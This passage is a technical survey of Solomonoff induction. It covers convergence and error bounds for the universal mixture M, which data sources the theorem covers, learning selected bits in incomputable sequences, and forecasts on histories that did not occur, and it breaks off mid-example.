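*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) states that M's error at every time t is at least 2^(-m(t)), up to a constant factor. This cannot be true, because M's errors on a computable sequence have a finite sum. Since m(t) eventually stays below log₂ log₂ t, the terms 2^(-m(t)) eventually exceed 1/log₂ t, so their sum is infinite. The bound does hold for the largest error from time t onwards.

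It also holds at every t for a forecast about the whole future, which is how Leike and Hutter use it. Their example is the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which corresponds here to the hypothesis that no 1 will ever appear. After t zeros, M's probability that a 1 will appear at some point is at least of order 2^(-m(t)), because one of the programs consistent with those zeros prints n zeros and then a 1, where n is the number with the shortest description among those no smaller than t. The probability M gives to the zeros never ending tends to 1, but more slowly than any computable rate.

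### How convergence can be both fast and slow

Hutter and Muchnik call M's convergence fast because the expected number of errors above any given size has a known bound, and a single run is very unlikely to exceed that bound by much. Convergence is also slow in the sense that the last of these errors can come very late, even if there are few of them.

At most 2^20 numbers have programs of 20 bits or fewer. On the all-zeros sequence, leaving constants aside, M therefore assigns a probability of at least one in a million to a 1 at only about a million time steps. A time step chosen at random from the first 2^100 has at most a 2^(-80) chance of being one of these. But the last of them is later than the largest number that a 20-bit program can print.

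Even a limit on the number of errors is useful only if it is small. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* describes convergence in mean sum as rapid only when the bound on the sum is of reasonable size. The bound may be too large if the source μ is complex, but the data can then supply much of the missing information. Let K(μ|x) be the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can also read the history x. By Hutter's bound, the expected sum of squared Hellinger distances after a history x of length n is at most (K(μ|x) + K(n)) ln 2, plus a constant.

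Hutter's example is a source that keeps printing the same picture. Each picture counts as one symbol and takes a million bits to describe. Before the first picture, the bound on the total error is about 693,000. After it, a short program can read the picture from the history and repeat it, so the bound drops to a constant that doesn't depend on the picture. The bound doesn't fall to 0 as more pictures are printed, because it includes that constant and the term K(n). The expected remaining error does tend to 0 almost surely because the total is finite, but this argument gives no rate of convergence.

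### What a single error can cost

The loss bounds in the previous section assume that every decision has a loss between 0 and 1. If losses can reach a million, the same bounds apply after dividing every loss by a million, but the resulting limit must then be multiplied by a million. On a sequence with a 100-bit program, M's more probable bit is wrong at most 100 times, but one of those mistakes could occur at the step with the highest stakes.

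If the stakes grow without limit, even the total cost can be infinite. Suppose a 1 after n zeros would cause damage of n, and insurance against it costs 1 each time. An agent that minimises expected loss under M buys insurance whenever M's probability for a 1 exceeds 1/n. This happens whenever n is a sufficiently large power of 2, so on the all-zeros sequence the agent pays infinitely many premiums for a 1 that never occurs. If the damage could never exceed 1,000, the agent would insure only when the probability was above 1/1,000. If a ten-bit program outputs the zeros, that could happen at most 6,931 times.

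## Which data sources are covered?

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the data come from a computable measure. The program that calculates the measure's probabilities may be extremely slow, because the theorem doesn't limit its running time.

### What a computable measure can be

A coin meets the condition if its bias is a computable number. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) defines a number as computable if an algorithm can produce a fraction within 2^(-s) of it for any s. The numbers 1/3, π/4 and the square root of 1/2 qualify.

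Sources with memory also qualify, such as one that repeats its last bit with probability 0.9, and so do computable sequences.

The theorem requires the rule that generates the data to be computable, but the data themselves can be incomputable. An infinite sequence of fair coin flips, for example, is almost surely incomputable, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability 0.

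Most coins fail the condition for the same reason. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a bias picked uniformly between 0 and 1 is incomputable with probability 1. The condition also excludes any source that is certain to print one particular incomputable sequence, such as the halting sequence, whose i-th bit is 1 if the i-th program eventually halts and 0 otherwise. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can compute this sequence.

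Sterkenburg takes the assumption about the data source to cover computable measures only. Because M also mixes over semimeasures, we might want to include sources that can stop producing output, but Sterkenburg finds it unclear what converging to such a source would mean.

### Why the bound can fail

The bound on the total error relies on dominance. If a source prints one sequence z with certainty, it gives every initial segment of z probability 1. Dominance then requires M to give each of these segments a probability of at least w, where w > 0 is the same for all of them. Schubert's *Predictability and Randomness* (1977) proves that a universal semimeasure does this only when z is computable.

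We can see why by counting. M's probabilities for the strings of any one length add up to at most 1, so if w is 1/1000, at most 1,000 strings of each length can have a probability of at least 1/1000. An algorithm can find these strings by approximating M from below, and a finite amount of extra information is enough to single out z among them, so a program could print z.

On an incomputable sequence, M's total log loss must therefore grow without limit, though possibly very slowly. Hutter shows that, for every sequence, the sum of M's errors over the first n bits is at most ln 2 times the length of the shortest program whose output begins with those bits.

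For the halting sequence, such a program needs only n and the number of 1s among the first n bits. It runs the first n programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The two numbers take about 2 log₂ n bits. Ignoring smaller terms, this is 40 bits for the first million bits of the sequence, so M's errors on those bits add up to at most about 28.

Putnam's construction always picks a next bit to which M assigns probability at most 1/2, so M's error on the resulting sequence is at least 1/2 at every step. Leike, following Shane Legg, notes that every predictor has such an adversarial sequence.

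M does not dominate some sources that are only slightly beyond the computable ones. Hutter's comparison of seven classes shows that these include measures whose values an algorithm can approximate only at an unknown rate, with estimates that may be too high or too low.

M can still dominate an incomputable source. Suppose a source tosses a coin with an incomputable bias once, then tosses a fair coin forever. It gives each string at most twice the probability that a fair coin would. Since M dominates the fair coin, it also dominates this source with half the constant. Halving the constant adds only about 0.35 to the bound on the total squared error.

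### A coin with an incomputable bias

If every toss has the same incomputable bias θ, the coin's distribution is not in the mixture, but a short program such as the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule can estimate θ from the data. After n tosses of which n₁ were 1s, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (n₁ + ½)/(n + 1) of being a 1. This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 3/4 if the first toss is a 1.

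On any string of n tosses, the rule's regret against the coin is at most ½ ln n + ln 2, whatever θ is. The rule is computable, so M's regret against it is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the rule's shortest program. M's regret against the coin is the sum of the two. Hutter uses this step to extend bounds for any computable predictor to M, even when the source is incomputable.

If the rule's shortest program has 100 bits, M's expected regret over a million tosses is at most 6.9 + 0.7 + 69.3 = 76.9. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected total of squared errors is at most half of this, or about 38.5. That averages less than 0.00004 per toss, or a typical error of about 0.006. Over a trillion tosses, the bound on the total rises only to 41.9, so the average error tends to 0.

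This cap keeps growing, and for all but countably many biases no constant bound can replace it. If a predictor's total squared error against the coin had a finite expected value, the predictor would give positive probability to the event that the frequency of 1s tends to exactly θ. These events are mutually exclusive for different biases, and only countably many mutually exclusive events can have positive probability. The argument applies to every predictor, so M is no worse than the alternatives in this respect.

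Leike considers what M can still learn about a coin whose bias r is incomputable. A predictor *merges strongly* with a source if its probabilities for all events, including events about the infinite future, approach the true ones. M merges strongly with every computable measure, but not with this coin. However, the mean error of M's next-bit forecasts over the first n tosses still tends to 0 almost surely as n grows.

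The argument for this uses coins with rational biases, which M dominates. If r is near 1/2, a coin whose bias is within 0.001 of r has an expected regret of at most about two millionths per toss. M's average regret therefore ends up at or below that level, and using rationals closer to r lowers the bound.

One step in Leike's argument against strong merging, that M gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency of 1s tends to r, fails for some incomputable r. For some of these numbers, such as Chaitin's Ω (the probability that a randomly chosen program halts), an algorithm can produce fractions that converge to r at an unknown rate. A source that uses the t-th fraction as its bias on toss t is computable, and its frequency of 1s tends to r. Since M dominates this source, it gives the event a positive probability. Leike's conclusion is still correct, because strong merging would keep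 μ(x)/M(x) bounded on almost every run, and a counting argument like the one for deterministic sources would then produce a program for r, which is impossible.

A predictor can converge on average and still make large errors forever. Leike describes one that does so even though its regret grows as slowly as we like. For M and the coin, the upper bound on the expected number of errors of 0.1 or more rises by about 58 with each tenfold increase in the number of tosses. The regret bound therefore does not show that these errors ever stop.

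The same method works for other sources with unknown numerical parameters. For example, a coin whose bias depends on the previous bit has two. According to Hutter, the regret for d parameters typically grows like (d/2) ln n. More generally, if some computable predictor's expected regret against the source grows more slowly than n, then so does M's.

If the bias is itself random, the theorem can apply in full. Suppose a machine picks a bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses that coin forever. The bias is almost surely incomputable, but the process as a whole is computable, because a program can easily calculate the probability of a string with n₁ 1s and n₀ 0s, which is n₁! n₀!/(n₀ + n₁ + 1)!. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* likewise notes that mixtures over continuous classes are usually computable even though most of their members are not. The process's forecasts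 are given by Laplace's rule, and M's total squared distance from them has a finite expected value. The expected total squared distance between M's forecasts and the bias is infinite, because the forecasts of Laplace's rule are also estimated from the tosses.

### Optimality without a source

On every sequence, M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most ln 2 times the length of the predictor's shortest program. The sequence may even come from an incomputable source or from an opponent who knows M's forecasts. The bound holds because multiplying the predictor's successive forecasts gives a computable measure, which M dominates. For example, M's excess loss over the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has the same cap on every string.

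Sterkenburg calls this property optimality and distinguishes it from reliability, the convergence to the true probabilities that Solomonoff's theorem establishes. Reliability requires an assumption about the source, but optimality does not, because it concerns only how M's losses compare with those of other predictors. Sterkenburg likens this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach granted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but argued that it succeeds if any method does.

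The restriction to computability now applies to forecasting methods. It is easier to defend there, because any method people can follow is presumably an algorithm. By that standard, however, M itself is not a possible method, because it is not computable.

On the adversarial sequence, M's log loss is at least ln 2 per bit, no better than always predicting 1/2. M is still optimal, but only in the sense that no computable predictor does much better. Over the first million bits, M's total loss is at least 693,147 nats, so the total loss of a predictor with a 100-bit program must be at least 693,077 nats.

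### Why bounded regret does not imply convergence

Sterkenburg says it is too much to expect M to converge on every sequence on which some computable predictor converges, but whether that is true depends on what "converges" means.

If the predictor's probability for the bit that actually comes next tends to 1, then M converges on the sequence too, because the sequence must be computable. From some time on, the predictor gives every actual bit a probability above 1/2. A program can therefore generate the whole sequence by storing the bits before that time and then repeatedly printing the bit to which the predictor gives the higher probability.

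Bounded regret does not guarantee that M's forecasts approach the other predictor's when the forecasts stay uncertain, even if the total losses stay close. For example, suppose every bit is 1, predictor A always gives a 1 probability 1/2, and predictor B alternates between 0.6 and 5/12. Their total log losses are equal after every second bit, because 0.6 · 5/12 = 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. After the other bits, B's total is lower by about 0.18. The totals never differ by more than that, but the forecasts always differ by at least 0.08.

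B's good forecasts make up for its bad ones. When A is the true source, this cannot keep happening on average, because B's expected regret is not negative at any step. The proof of Solomonoff's theorem depends on this fact, and nothing similar holds for an arbitrary sequence.

Any two universal predictors dominate each other, so their total log losses on any sequence differ by at most a constant, and the difference between their average losses per bit goes to zero. Yet Sterkenburg reports a theorem from his thesis that on some sequences, the forecasts of two universal predictors never come to agree. These sequences have total probability 0 under any computable source, because both predictors almost surely converge to the true probabilities.

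This result affects a common defence of Solomonoff's method against the objection that M depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the defence, which is that predictors based on different machines converge as the data accumulate. But this defence also needs an assumption about the source. If a source is certain to print a sequence on which two universal predictors disagree for ever, more data will not settle which machine to use.

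### Is computability a mild assumption?

Hutter regards the assumption as mild because the class of computable measures is very large and because, he argues, finding a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. This second argument depends on the stronger, physical version of the thesis, that nature itself is computable. The original thesis is only that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically. A non-computable process in nature would contradict it only if someone could use the process to calculate.

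Sterkenburg considers that version hard to evaluate. Observation alone cannot refute it, since every finite record is the beginning of some computable sequence.

The statistician Mark Schervish quipped in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The philosopher Colin Howson objected more generally that every prior suits some circumstances and not others, so none is universal. On this view, assuming that the source is computable is still an inductive assumption, however many sources it allows.

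Howson is right that M's reliability depends on an assumption, as the adversarial sequence shows. If the assumption is false, how much M's predictions suffer depends on the source. Sterkenburg points out that a predictor with a mistaken assumption can do very badly, but may still do well if some measure in its mixture happens to fit the data.

The coin with an incomputable bias is a case of this kind, and it supports Hutter better than the argument from physics does. There is no obvious reason why the constants of nature should have computable digits, but if a source is incomputable only because a few of its constants are, M's regret typically grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. The objection is much stronger for a source like the adversarial sequence, where no computable predictor does appreciably better than guessing.

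## Can it learn a simple pattern in data that has no computable source?

In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11 …, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule (they could be the halting sequence, for example). Nobody can expect good forecasts of all the odd bits, but the even bits look easy to predict. Hutter (2009) remarked in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that every child would soon predict the even bits perfectly, but that nobody knew whether M would.

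Solomonoff's theorem doesn't answer this question because it assumes a computable source. If the odd bits were fair coin tosses, the source would be computable. It would give each even bit probability 1 or 0, so the bound on log loss would also limit the sum of the errors on those bits, rather than the sum of their squares. For a 100-bit source, M's expected errors on the even bits would add up to at most 69.3. This argument requires a computable μ, which doesn't exist when the odd bits have no computable source.

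Online classification, which means learning to label examples one after another, has the same form. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, describe a sequence that alternates between images of characters and the codes of those characters. A fairly simple rule probably gives the code for each image, but there may be no simple or even computable distribution behind the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov use the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. Even if films come from a computable source, K(μ) counts every bit needed to describe that source. If the description takes a million bits, the bound on the total squared error is about 347,000, however short the program that tells the films apart.

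### Why dominance is not enough

M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, even on arbitrary sequences. Suppose each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. A computable predictor that gives each odd bit probability 1/2 and its repetition probability 1 then loses ln 2 per pair. If M does no better than 1/2 on the odd bits, its total loss on the even bits is at most a constant, so its errors there have a finite sum. But if M predicts some of the odd bits well, the bound allows additional loss on the even bits equal to what M saved on the odd ones.

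A mixture of two hypotheses can fail to learn a simple pattern. Hypothesis A is that the odd bits are fair coin tosses and each even bit repeats the one before. Hypothesis B is that every odd bit is 1 and the even bits are fair coin tosses. Suppose they start with equal weights and the sequence is all 1s, which fits the pattern in A. Both hypotheses give each pair of 1s a probability of 1/2, so their weights are equal again after every pair. After the next odd bit, B has two thirds of the weight, because it predicted that bit with certainty. The mixture therefore gives the even bit a probability of 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3 of repeating the odd bit, and this probability stays the same for every later pair.

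M avoids this failure because it also includes the hypothesis that every bit is 1. But a similar failure is possible for a predictor that dominates everything M dominates. We can choose the odd bits so that normalised M gives each of them a probability of at most 1/2, and have each even bit repeat the odd bit before it. We then mix normalised M, in equal parts, with a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to these odd bits and treats the even bits as coin tosses. The new predictor still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, with half the constant, but it never gives a correct even bit a probability above 2/3. A proof that M learns the pattern must therefore use more than dominance. It can use the fact that an algorithm can approximate M from below, which is not true of the added hypothesis.

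### Normalised M learns every total computable rule

Lattimore and colleagues consider a rule that reads the history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. They assume that the rule is total, meaning it does one or the other for every history, and that its predictions on the actual sequence are always right. They prove that normalised M's probability for the predicted bits then tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

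The proof uses the set of all strings on which the rule makes its first mistake at the last bit. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. An algorithm can recognise them, because the rule always gives an answer. The strings 1, 01, 001, … in the earlier argument about a run of zeros had the same two properties, so the same bound holds here. M's probability for a string y in the set is at most a constant times 2^(-K(y)), where K(y) is the length of the shortest program that prints y and halts.

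Changing the last bit of y from the wrong bit to the correct one changes K(y) by at most a constant. Normalised M's probability for the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the ratio

R(x) = 2^(-K(x)) / M(x),

where x is the history including the correct bit. Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the probability that a random program prints x and halts. The denominator is the probability that a random program prints x and then does anything whatever. The ratio doesn't tend to 0 over all strings. It stays above a positive constant on the strings that consist of n zeros and a 1, for example. But these strings do not lie along one infinite sequence, and Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that R(x) does tend to 0 along every infinite sequence. This completes the argument.

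The four mathematicians did not publish their proof, and Lattimore and colleagues cite it as a private communication. Miller sent a copy to Andreev and Kumok, who mention the result in *The sum 2^(KM(x)-K(x)) over all prefixes* (2014). Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version and found none, but their own results supply a proof. They show that for every exponent γ above 1, the sum of R(x)^γ along any infinite sequence is finite, so R(x) must tend to 0.

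The rule can take any amount of time to reach its answer, and it can run for ever on histories that do not occur in the actual sequence. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a sequence that lists programs that each print something, with each program followed by the first bit it prints. Normalised M learns to predict these output bits, even though the only general way to find them is to run the programs.

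The proof does not cover a rule that runs for ever on histories that actually occur. For example, a rule could try to predict only the 1s of the halting sequence by running each program and announcing a 1 if it halts. Given a program that never halts, the rule also runs for ever, so it neither makes a prediction nor declares that it is abstaining. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that convergence can fail for rules like this.

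### Why normalisation matters

The choice between M and normalised M affects only constants when the source is computable, but Lattimore and colleagues show that it can determine whether forecasts of the repeated bits converge.

The first step is to construct strings after which M leaks almost all of its probability. For a given number n, the construction starts with the empty string z and follows the approximations to M from below. Whenever the approximation for z followed by some bit rises above 2^(-n), it extends z by the other bit. Each extension leaves more than 2^(-n) of M's probability on the branch not taken, so the process stops after fewer than 2^n extensions. M then gives each one-bit continuation of z a probability of at most 2^(-n).

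M's probability for z itself is much larger. A program with n built in can follow the same process, print z as it grows, and then run forever without printing anything more. So M(z) is at least of order 2^(-K(n)), which is at least about 1/n². For n = 50, ignoring constant factors, the probabilities M gives to 0 and 1 after z add up to at most about 4 in a trillion.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings end to end, choosing each one extreme enough to outweigh the influence of those before it. Along the resulting sequence, the sum of M's forecasts for 0 and 1 comes close to zero infinitely often. They then write every bit twice. A program that prints the first n bits of the original sequence and hangs can be changed to print each bit twice but hang just before repeating the nth. At infinitely many even positions, such programs contribute at least a fixed positive share of M's probability,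 so unnormalised M's forecast for the correct bit can't converge to 1.

Unnormalised M's forecast for the correct bit still stays above some positive constant, while its forecast for the wrong bit tends to 0, so someone who always guesses the more probable bit will eventually be right about every even bit. Normalising doesn't make the forecasts any less computable. An algorithm can approximate the next-bit forecasts of both versions, but only at an unknown rate. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think that the failure occurs for some universal semimeasures and not for others, and they use normalised forecasts throughout.

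### How large the errors on repeated bits are

Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the errors on the predictable bits add up to at most a constant times the complexity of the rule, as they do for a computable sequence. On repeated bits, the error is R(x) up to a constant factor, where x now consists of the odd-numbered bits so far. R(x) is an upper bound because writing every bit of x twice changes K(x) and M(x) very little. It is also a lower bound because the shortest program for x needs only a constant number of extra bits to print the repeated sequence with a mistake at the end, and any program for the repeated sequence can be changed to print x by skipping every second bit.

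If the odd bits are all 0, the whole sequence is computable, so the errors have a finite sum. The sum is also finite if the odd bits pass every effective test of randomness for a fair coin. In that case R(x) is at most a constant times 2^(n-K(x)), and these terms have a finite sum by a theorem of Joseph Miller and Liang Yu, which Andreev and Kumok cite.

Between these extremes, the sum can be infinite. Andreev and Kumok proved this for R(x), answering a question from Miller. Like the halting sequence, the odd bits in their construction can even record which numbers some algorithm eventually lists. They also showed that the sum would stay bounded if the universal semimeasure had access to the halting sequence, so the problem comes from approximating M by an ordinary algorithm.

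Bauwens and Kuznetsov extend the analysis to other patterns and add rates. They describe a pattern by the set of strings it allows, and assume that a program of k bits decides whether a string belongs to the set. A bit is fixed if the pattern allows only one value for it. For every exponent γ above 1, they prove that

the sum of (error)^γ over all fixed bits ≤ C · k^(2γ) · 2^(γk),

where C depends on γ but not on the pattern. Large errors therefore stop eventually, but the bound on their number is enormous. For squared errors and a 100-bit pattern, it is about 10^68 without the constant, whereas the errors on a whole computable sequence with a 100-bit program add up to about 69 at most. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a bound polynomial in k holds for all patterns.

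For γ = 1, they show that on some sequences the total error on the fixed bits among the first N bits is at least a constant times log N / log log N, for infinitely many N. This holds for repeated bits and for any computable pattern that keeps alternating regularly between free and fixed bits. It also holds for online classification, where N counts the examples, even when the correct label is always 0. log N / log log N grows very slowly, so with natural logarithms it is about 5.3 when N is a million and 8.3 when N is a trillion. Their upper bound for the first N bits grows much faster, like (log N)² · (log log N)².

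### The game behind the proofs

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok devised. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns on the infinite tree of binary strings. Alice places weights w(x) on strings, with a total of at most 1. Bob sends one unit of flow from the empty string through the branches, so that B(x0) + B(x1) never exceeds B(x). Both can increase their values but never decrease them. Alice wins if the sum of (w(x)/B(x))^γ along some path exceeds a limit s that the players know in advance.

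Alice's weight at x represents the probability of breaking the pattern just after x, and Bob's flow represents a semimeasure meant to keep up with her weights. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, let Alice's weights follow the approximations to M's own probabilities of breaking the pattern. Bob's replies then define a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Since M dominates it, the sum of the γ-th powers of M's errors is bounded. If Alice has a computable winning strategy instead, let Bob's flow follow the approximations to M. Alice's weights are then lower semicomputable, so M's probabilities of breaking the pattern are at least a constant times her weights, and the errors are correspondingly large.

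If Alice had to announce all her weights at the start, Bob could keep the sum for γ = 1 at or below 1 by dividing his flow in proportion to the weight in each branch. He can't when she reveals them gradually. Suppose she first puts 1/4 on the string 0 and 1/4 on 00. To keep the sum within 1, Bob must send at least 1/2 to 0. If he sends more than 1/2, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1. Alice puts her other 1/2 there, and the ratio exceeds 1. If he sends exactly 1/2 to 0, all of it must go on to 00. Alice then puts her other 1/2 on 01, where Bob can never send more than 1/2. The sum along that path is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

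Andreev and Kumok repeat this trick inside smaller subtrees to reach any sum they like. As long as Alice has weight in reserve, she can punish Bob for sending too much flow to one side. Bauwens and Kuznetsov estimate the length of the strings this requires. Raising the sum from s − 1 to s takes about 2^(4s) nested games, so the sum grows roughly like the logarithm of the strings' length.

Bob wins when γ is above 1. Whenever too many strings on one path have a ratio above 2^(-i), he sends enough extra flow down that path to correct one of them. That flow also passes through all the other such strings on the path, so he can keep their number below i(i + 1) · 2^i without sending more than one unit in total. The γ-th powers of their ratios add up to at most about i² · 2^((1-γ)i) at each level i, and the sum over all levels is finite. Bob's limit is 268 for squared errors and about 57,000 for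 γ = 1.1.

The enormous factor in the general bound comes from the last step of the proof. M dominates Bob's semimeasure with a constant of about 2^(-k), so each error can be about 2^k times as large as Bob's ratio. In Solomonoff's proof, the same constant bounds the product of all the forecasts, so only its logarithm enters the bound on the total error.

### A better bound for classifiers

When a program computes the labels within a known time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove an error bound that is polynomial in k instead of exponential. The time limit can be any computable function of k and the input length. For every sequence of inputs, the sum of the γ-th powers of the errors on the labels is at most a constant times k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ). For squared errors and a 100-bit classifier, the bound is about 2 billion without the constant, compared with 10^68 from the general bound.

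The time limit lets an algorithm list all the classifiers with programs of fewer than k bits. Bob can then play one strategy against all of them, and describing that strategy takes only slightly more bits than describing k. But there are nearly 2^k classifiers, and dividing his flow equally among them would bring back the exponential factor.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid this with an idea from the halving algorithm, a standard method in online learning. At each input, Bob follows the label that most of the remaining classifiers give. If the true classifier gives a different label, it is among at most half of the remaining classifiers. This happens fewer than k times, so Bob needs only k separate games. The method also works for longer labels of a fixed length, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know how to extend it to labels of any length.

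All of these results concern labels and patterns without randomness. Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when a computable rule gives only the probabilities of the selected bits. The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* describes a simple case, in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses and an adversary with incomputable powers chooses each even bit after seeing all the earlier bits but none of the future ones. The post asks whether M's forecasts for the coin tosses converge to 1/2.

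### Will the sun always rise?

Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply their result to Laplace's question about the sunrise. If the sequence records only sunrises, with a 0 each time the sun rises, M's probability that the zeros continue forever tends to 1 as the record of zeros grows. But if only the even bits record sunrises and the odd bits contain other information, some choices of odd bits can make the sum of M's errors on the even bits infinite, even when every even bit is 0.

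Let eₙ be the probability M gives to a 1 on day n, just before it sees that day's even bit. The product of its forecasts for a 0 from day N onwards is

(1 − e_N)(1 − e_(N+1))(1 − e_(N+2)) …,

which is at most e^(-(e_N + e_(N+1) + …)). When the errors have an infinite sum, this product is 0 for every N, no matter how many sunrises M has already seen. Yet the forecast for each coming day still tends to 1. If eₙ were 1/n, for example, then after a million sunrises the forecasts for the next million would multiply to about one half.

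In the paper's thought experiment, two people forecast with M. One receives only the sunrise record, perhaps with some random bits, and becomes almost sure that the sun will always rise. The other also has a black box that produces a bit every day, with no claimed connection to the sun. This second person may come to expect that the sun will some day fail to rise, while growing ever more confident that it will rise the next day.

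Bauwens and Kuznetsov themselves raise objections to this reading. The product takes each day's odd bit as given when it arrives, whereas the probability that M assigns today to an endless run of sunrises has to average over all the odd bits that might come. A person would hold the second forecaster's expectation today only by concentrating belief on one harmful sequence of odd bits. Every such sequence is also incomputable. These objections are strong because no computable source, however strange, has a positive probability of producing a harmful sequence.

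### Forecasting only the selected bits

Their remaining objection is that someone who cares only about sunrises doesn't need a forecast for the odd bits. *On-line probability, complexity and randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008) develops a theory for such cases. In the paper's example, a referee tosses a coin before each game of a tournament. We would be suspicious if the tosses always matched some simple function of the results of earlier games, even though nobody has a probability distribution for the game results.

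An online semimeasure gives probabilities only to the selected bits. Its value stays the same when an input arrives. When a selected bit arrives, the value is divided between the two possible bits, 0 and 1, as in an ordinary semimeasure. Chernov and colleagues prove that some lower semicomputable online semimeasure dominates all the others.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program computes the labels, this predictor's errors on them again have a finite sum, at most k ln 2 plus a constant, for every sequence of inputs. The proof is the same as for a computable sequence. Each input contributes a factor of 1, so the product of the forecasts for the labels equals the value of the online semimeasure on the whole history. Dominance keeps this value above a constant times 2^(-k). The bound needs neither normalisation nor a time limit.

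In the earlier example with hypotheses A and B, online forecasting removes the credit that B gained on the odd bits. A predicts every even bit correctly, and B's weight halves relative to A's with each pair. After ten pairs, the forecast probability that the next even bit will repeat the odd bit before it is 0.9995.

Any computable measure splits into a computable online predictor for the odd bits and another for the even bits. Bauwens (2013), in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, proves that lower semicomputable semimeasures need not split into lower semicomputable parts this way. The shortest programs for the two online tasks can therefore be much longer in total than the shortest program for the whole string. Bauwens and Marchenko (2025), in *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive*, show that when the programs have limited memory,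 the two lengths sum to approximately the length of the shortest program for the whole string.

In online forecasting, someone must say in advance which bits are inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that this may be impossible if a person worries about several catastrophes and each depends on bits that serve as inputs for another.

The forum post *Subsequence Induction (draft)* takes another approach, letting each program in a mixture choose which bits to forecast. Online learning has a standard method for weighting such "sleeping experts". A program keeps its weight when it abstains. When it makes a forecast, the method multiplies its weight by its probability for the bit that occurred and divides by the mixture's probability for that bit. The total weight never changes, so no program can outperform the mixture by more than a constant factor on the bits it chose. If a program starts with 2^(-100)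 of the total weight and predicts all its chosen bits correctly, the mixture's errors on those bits add up to at most 69.3. The draft sets a time limit for answering and treats any program still running at the limit as abstaining.

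## What does the theorem say about histories that did not occur?

Every convergence result so far concerns forecasts along the sequence that actually occurs. This leaves out two kinds of forecast, which are easy to confuse. The first is the probability M gives, after each realised history, to the bit that does not come next. This may be far from the true probability. The second is any forecast M makes after a finite string that the data never began with.

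### The bit that did not come

Hutter and Muchnik call the symbol that comes next on-sequence and any other symbol off-sequence. The differences converge for both kinds, but the ratios are guaranteed to converge only for on-sequence symbols.

If an off-sequence symbol's true probability stays above some fixed positive level, the ratio between its predicted and true probabilities also tends to 1, because the difference between them becomes negligible relative to the true probability. The ratio can fail to converge to 1 only if the true probability gets arbitrarily close to 0.

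In Hutter and Muchnik's example, the nth bit is a 1 with probability 1/(2n³), whatever came before. That probability is 1/2 for the first bit, 1/16 for the second, and one in two billion for the thousandth. An endless run of zeros is an ordinary outcome, with probability ½ · 15/16 · 53/54 · …, or about 0.45.

An earlier section showed that after n zeros, the probability M gives to a 1 is 2^(-K(n)) up to a constant factor. K(n) is at most about 2 log₂ n, so this probability is at least of order 1/n². The true probability is 1/(2n³), so M's is too high by a factor of at least order n, which grows without limit. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 2,000 after a thousand zeros. After 2^100 zeros it is more than 10^86, because 2^100 has a short description and K(n) is therefore small.

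The ratio for the bits that occur still tends to 1. Overestimating the probability of a 1 would affect that ratio only if a 1 occurred, and the expected number of 1s after the thousandth bit is about one four-millionth. Almost surely, the source prints only finitely many 1s. After the last 1, every bit is a 0, and both probabilities of a 0 approach 1.

M can overestimate the probability of a rare off-sequence bit by any factor, but on any one run it almost surely underestimates it by at most a constant factor. The ratio M(1|x)/μ(1|x) equals M(x1)/μ(x1) divided by M(x)/μ(x). Dominance keeps the first quotient above the constant w, and the second almost surely stays below some finite number. The constant factor can be enormous if μ has a long program.

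### Strings the data never began with

M's forecast that the symbol b will follow a string x is M(xb)/M(x), a number fixed before any data arrive. The data determine only which of these forecasts applies.

Solomonoff's theorem weights the squared error after each history by that history's probability, so M can be badly wrong after almost every string without violating the bound. Suppose the source is a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9. The theorem also holds for a fair coin, which makes all strings of a given length equally likely, so M's forecast must be close to 1/2 after nearly all long strings. After those strings, M's probability for 1 is about 0.4 below the biased coin's 0.9.

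However, the biased coin hardly ever produces them. Fewer than two in a billion 1,000-bit strings have more than 600 1s, but the probability that the biased coin produces any of the other strings is less than 10^(-135). M's forecast after those other strings is also reasonable, since anyone who saw a long patternless string with equal numbers of 0s and 1s would expect a fair coin.

M can also predict well on histories that did not occur. If a fair coin's first toss is a 0, M would still have converged on almost every sequence beginning with a 1. The guarantee weakens as a history becomes less probable, and it disappears for histories of probability 0.

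For example, suppose that a source always prints a 0 first and then tosses a fair coin. Let M be any universal mixture, and define two others:

- M₁ is 0.01 · M plus 0.99 times the measure that prints only 1s.
- M₂ is 0.01 · M plus 0.99 times the measure that prints a single 1 and then only 0s.

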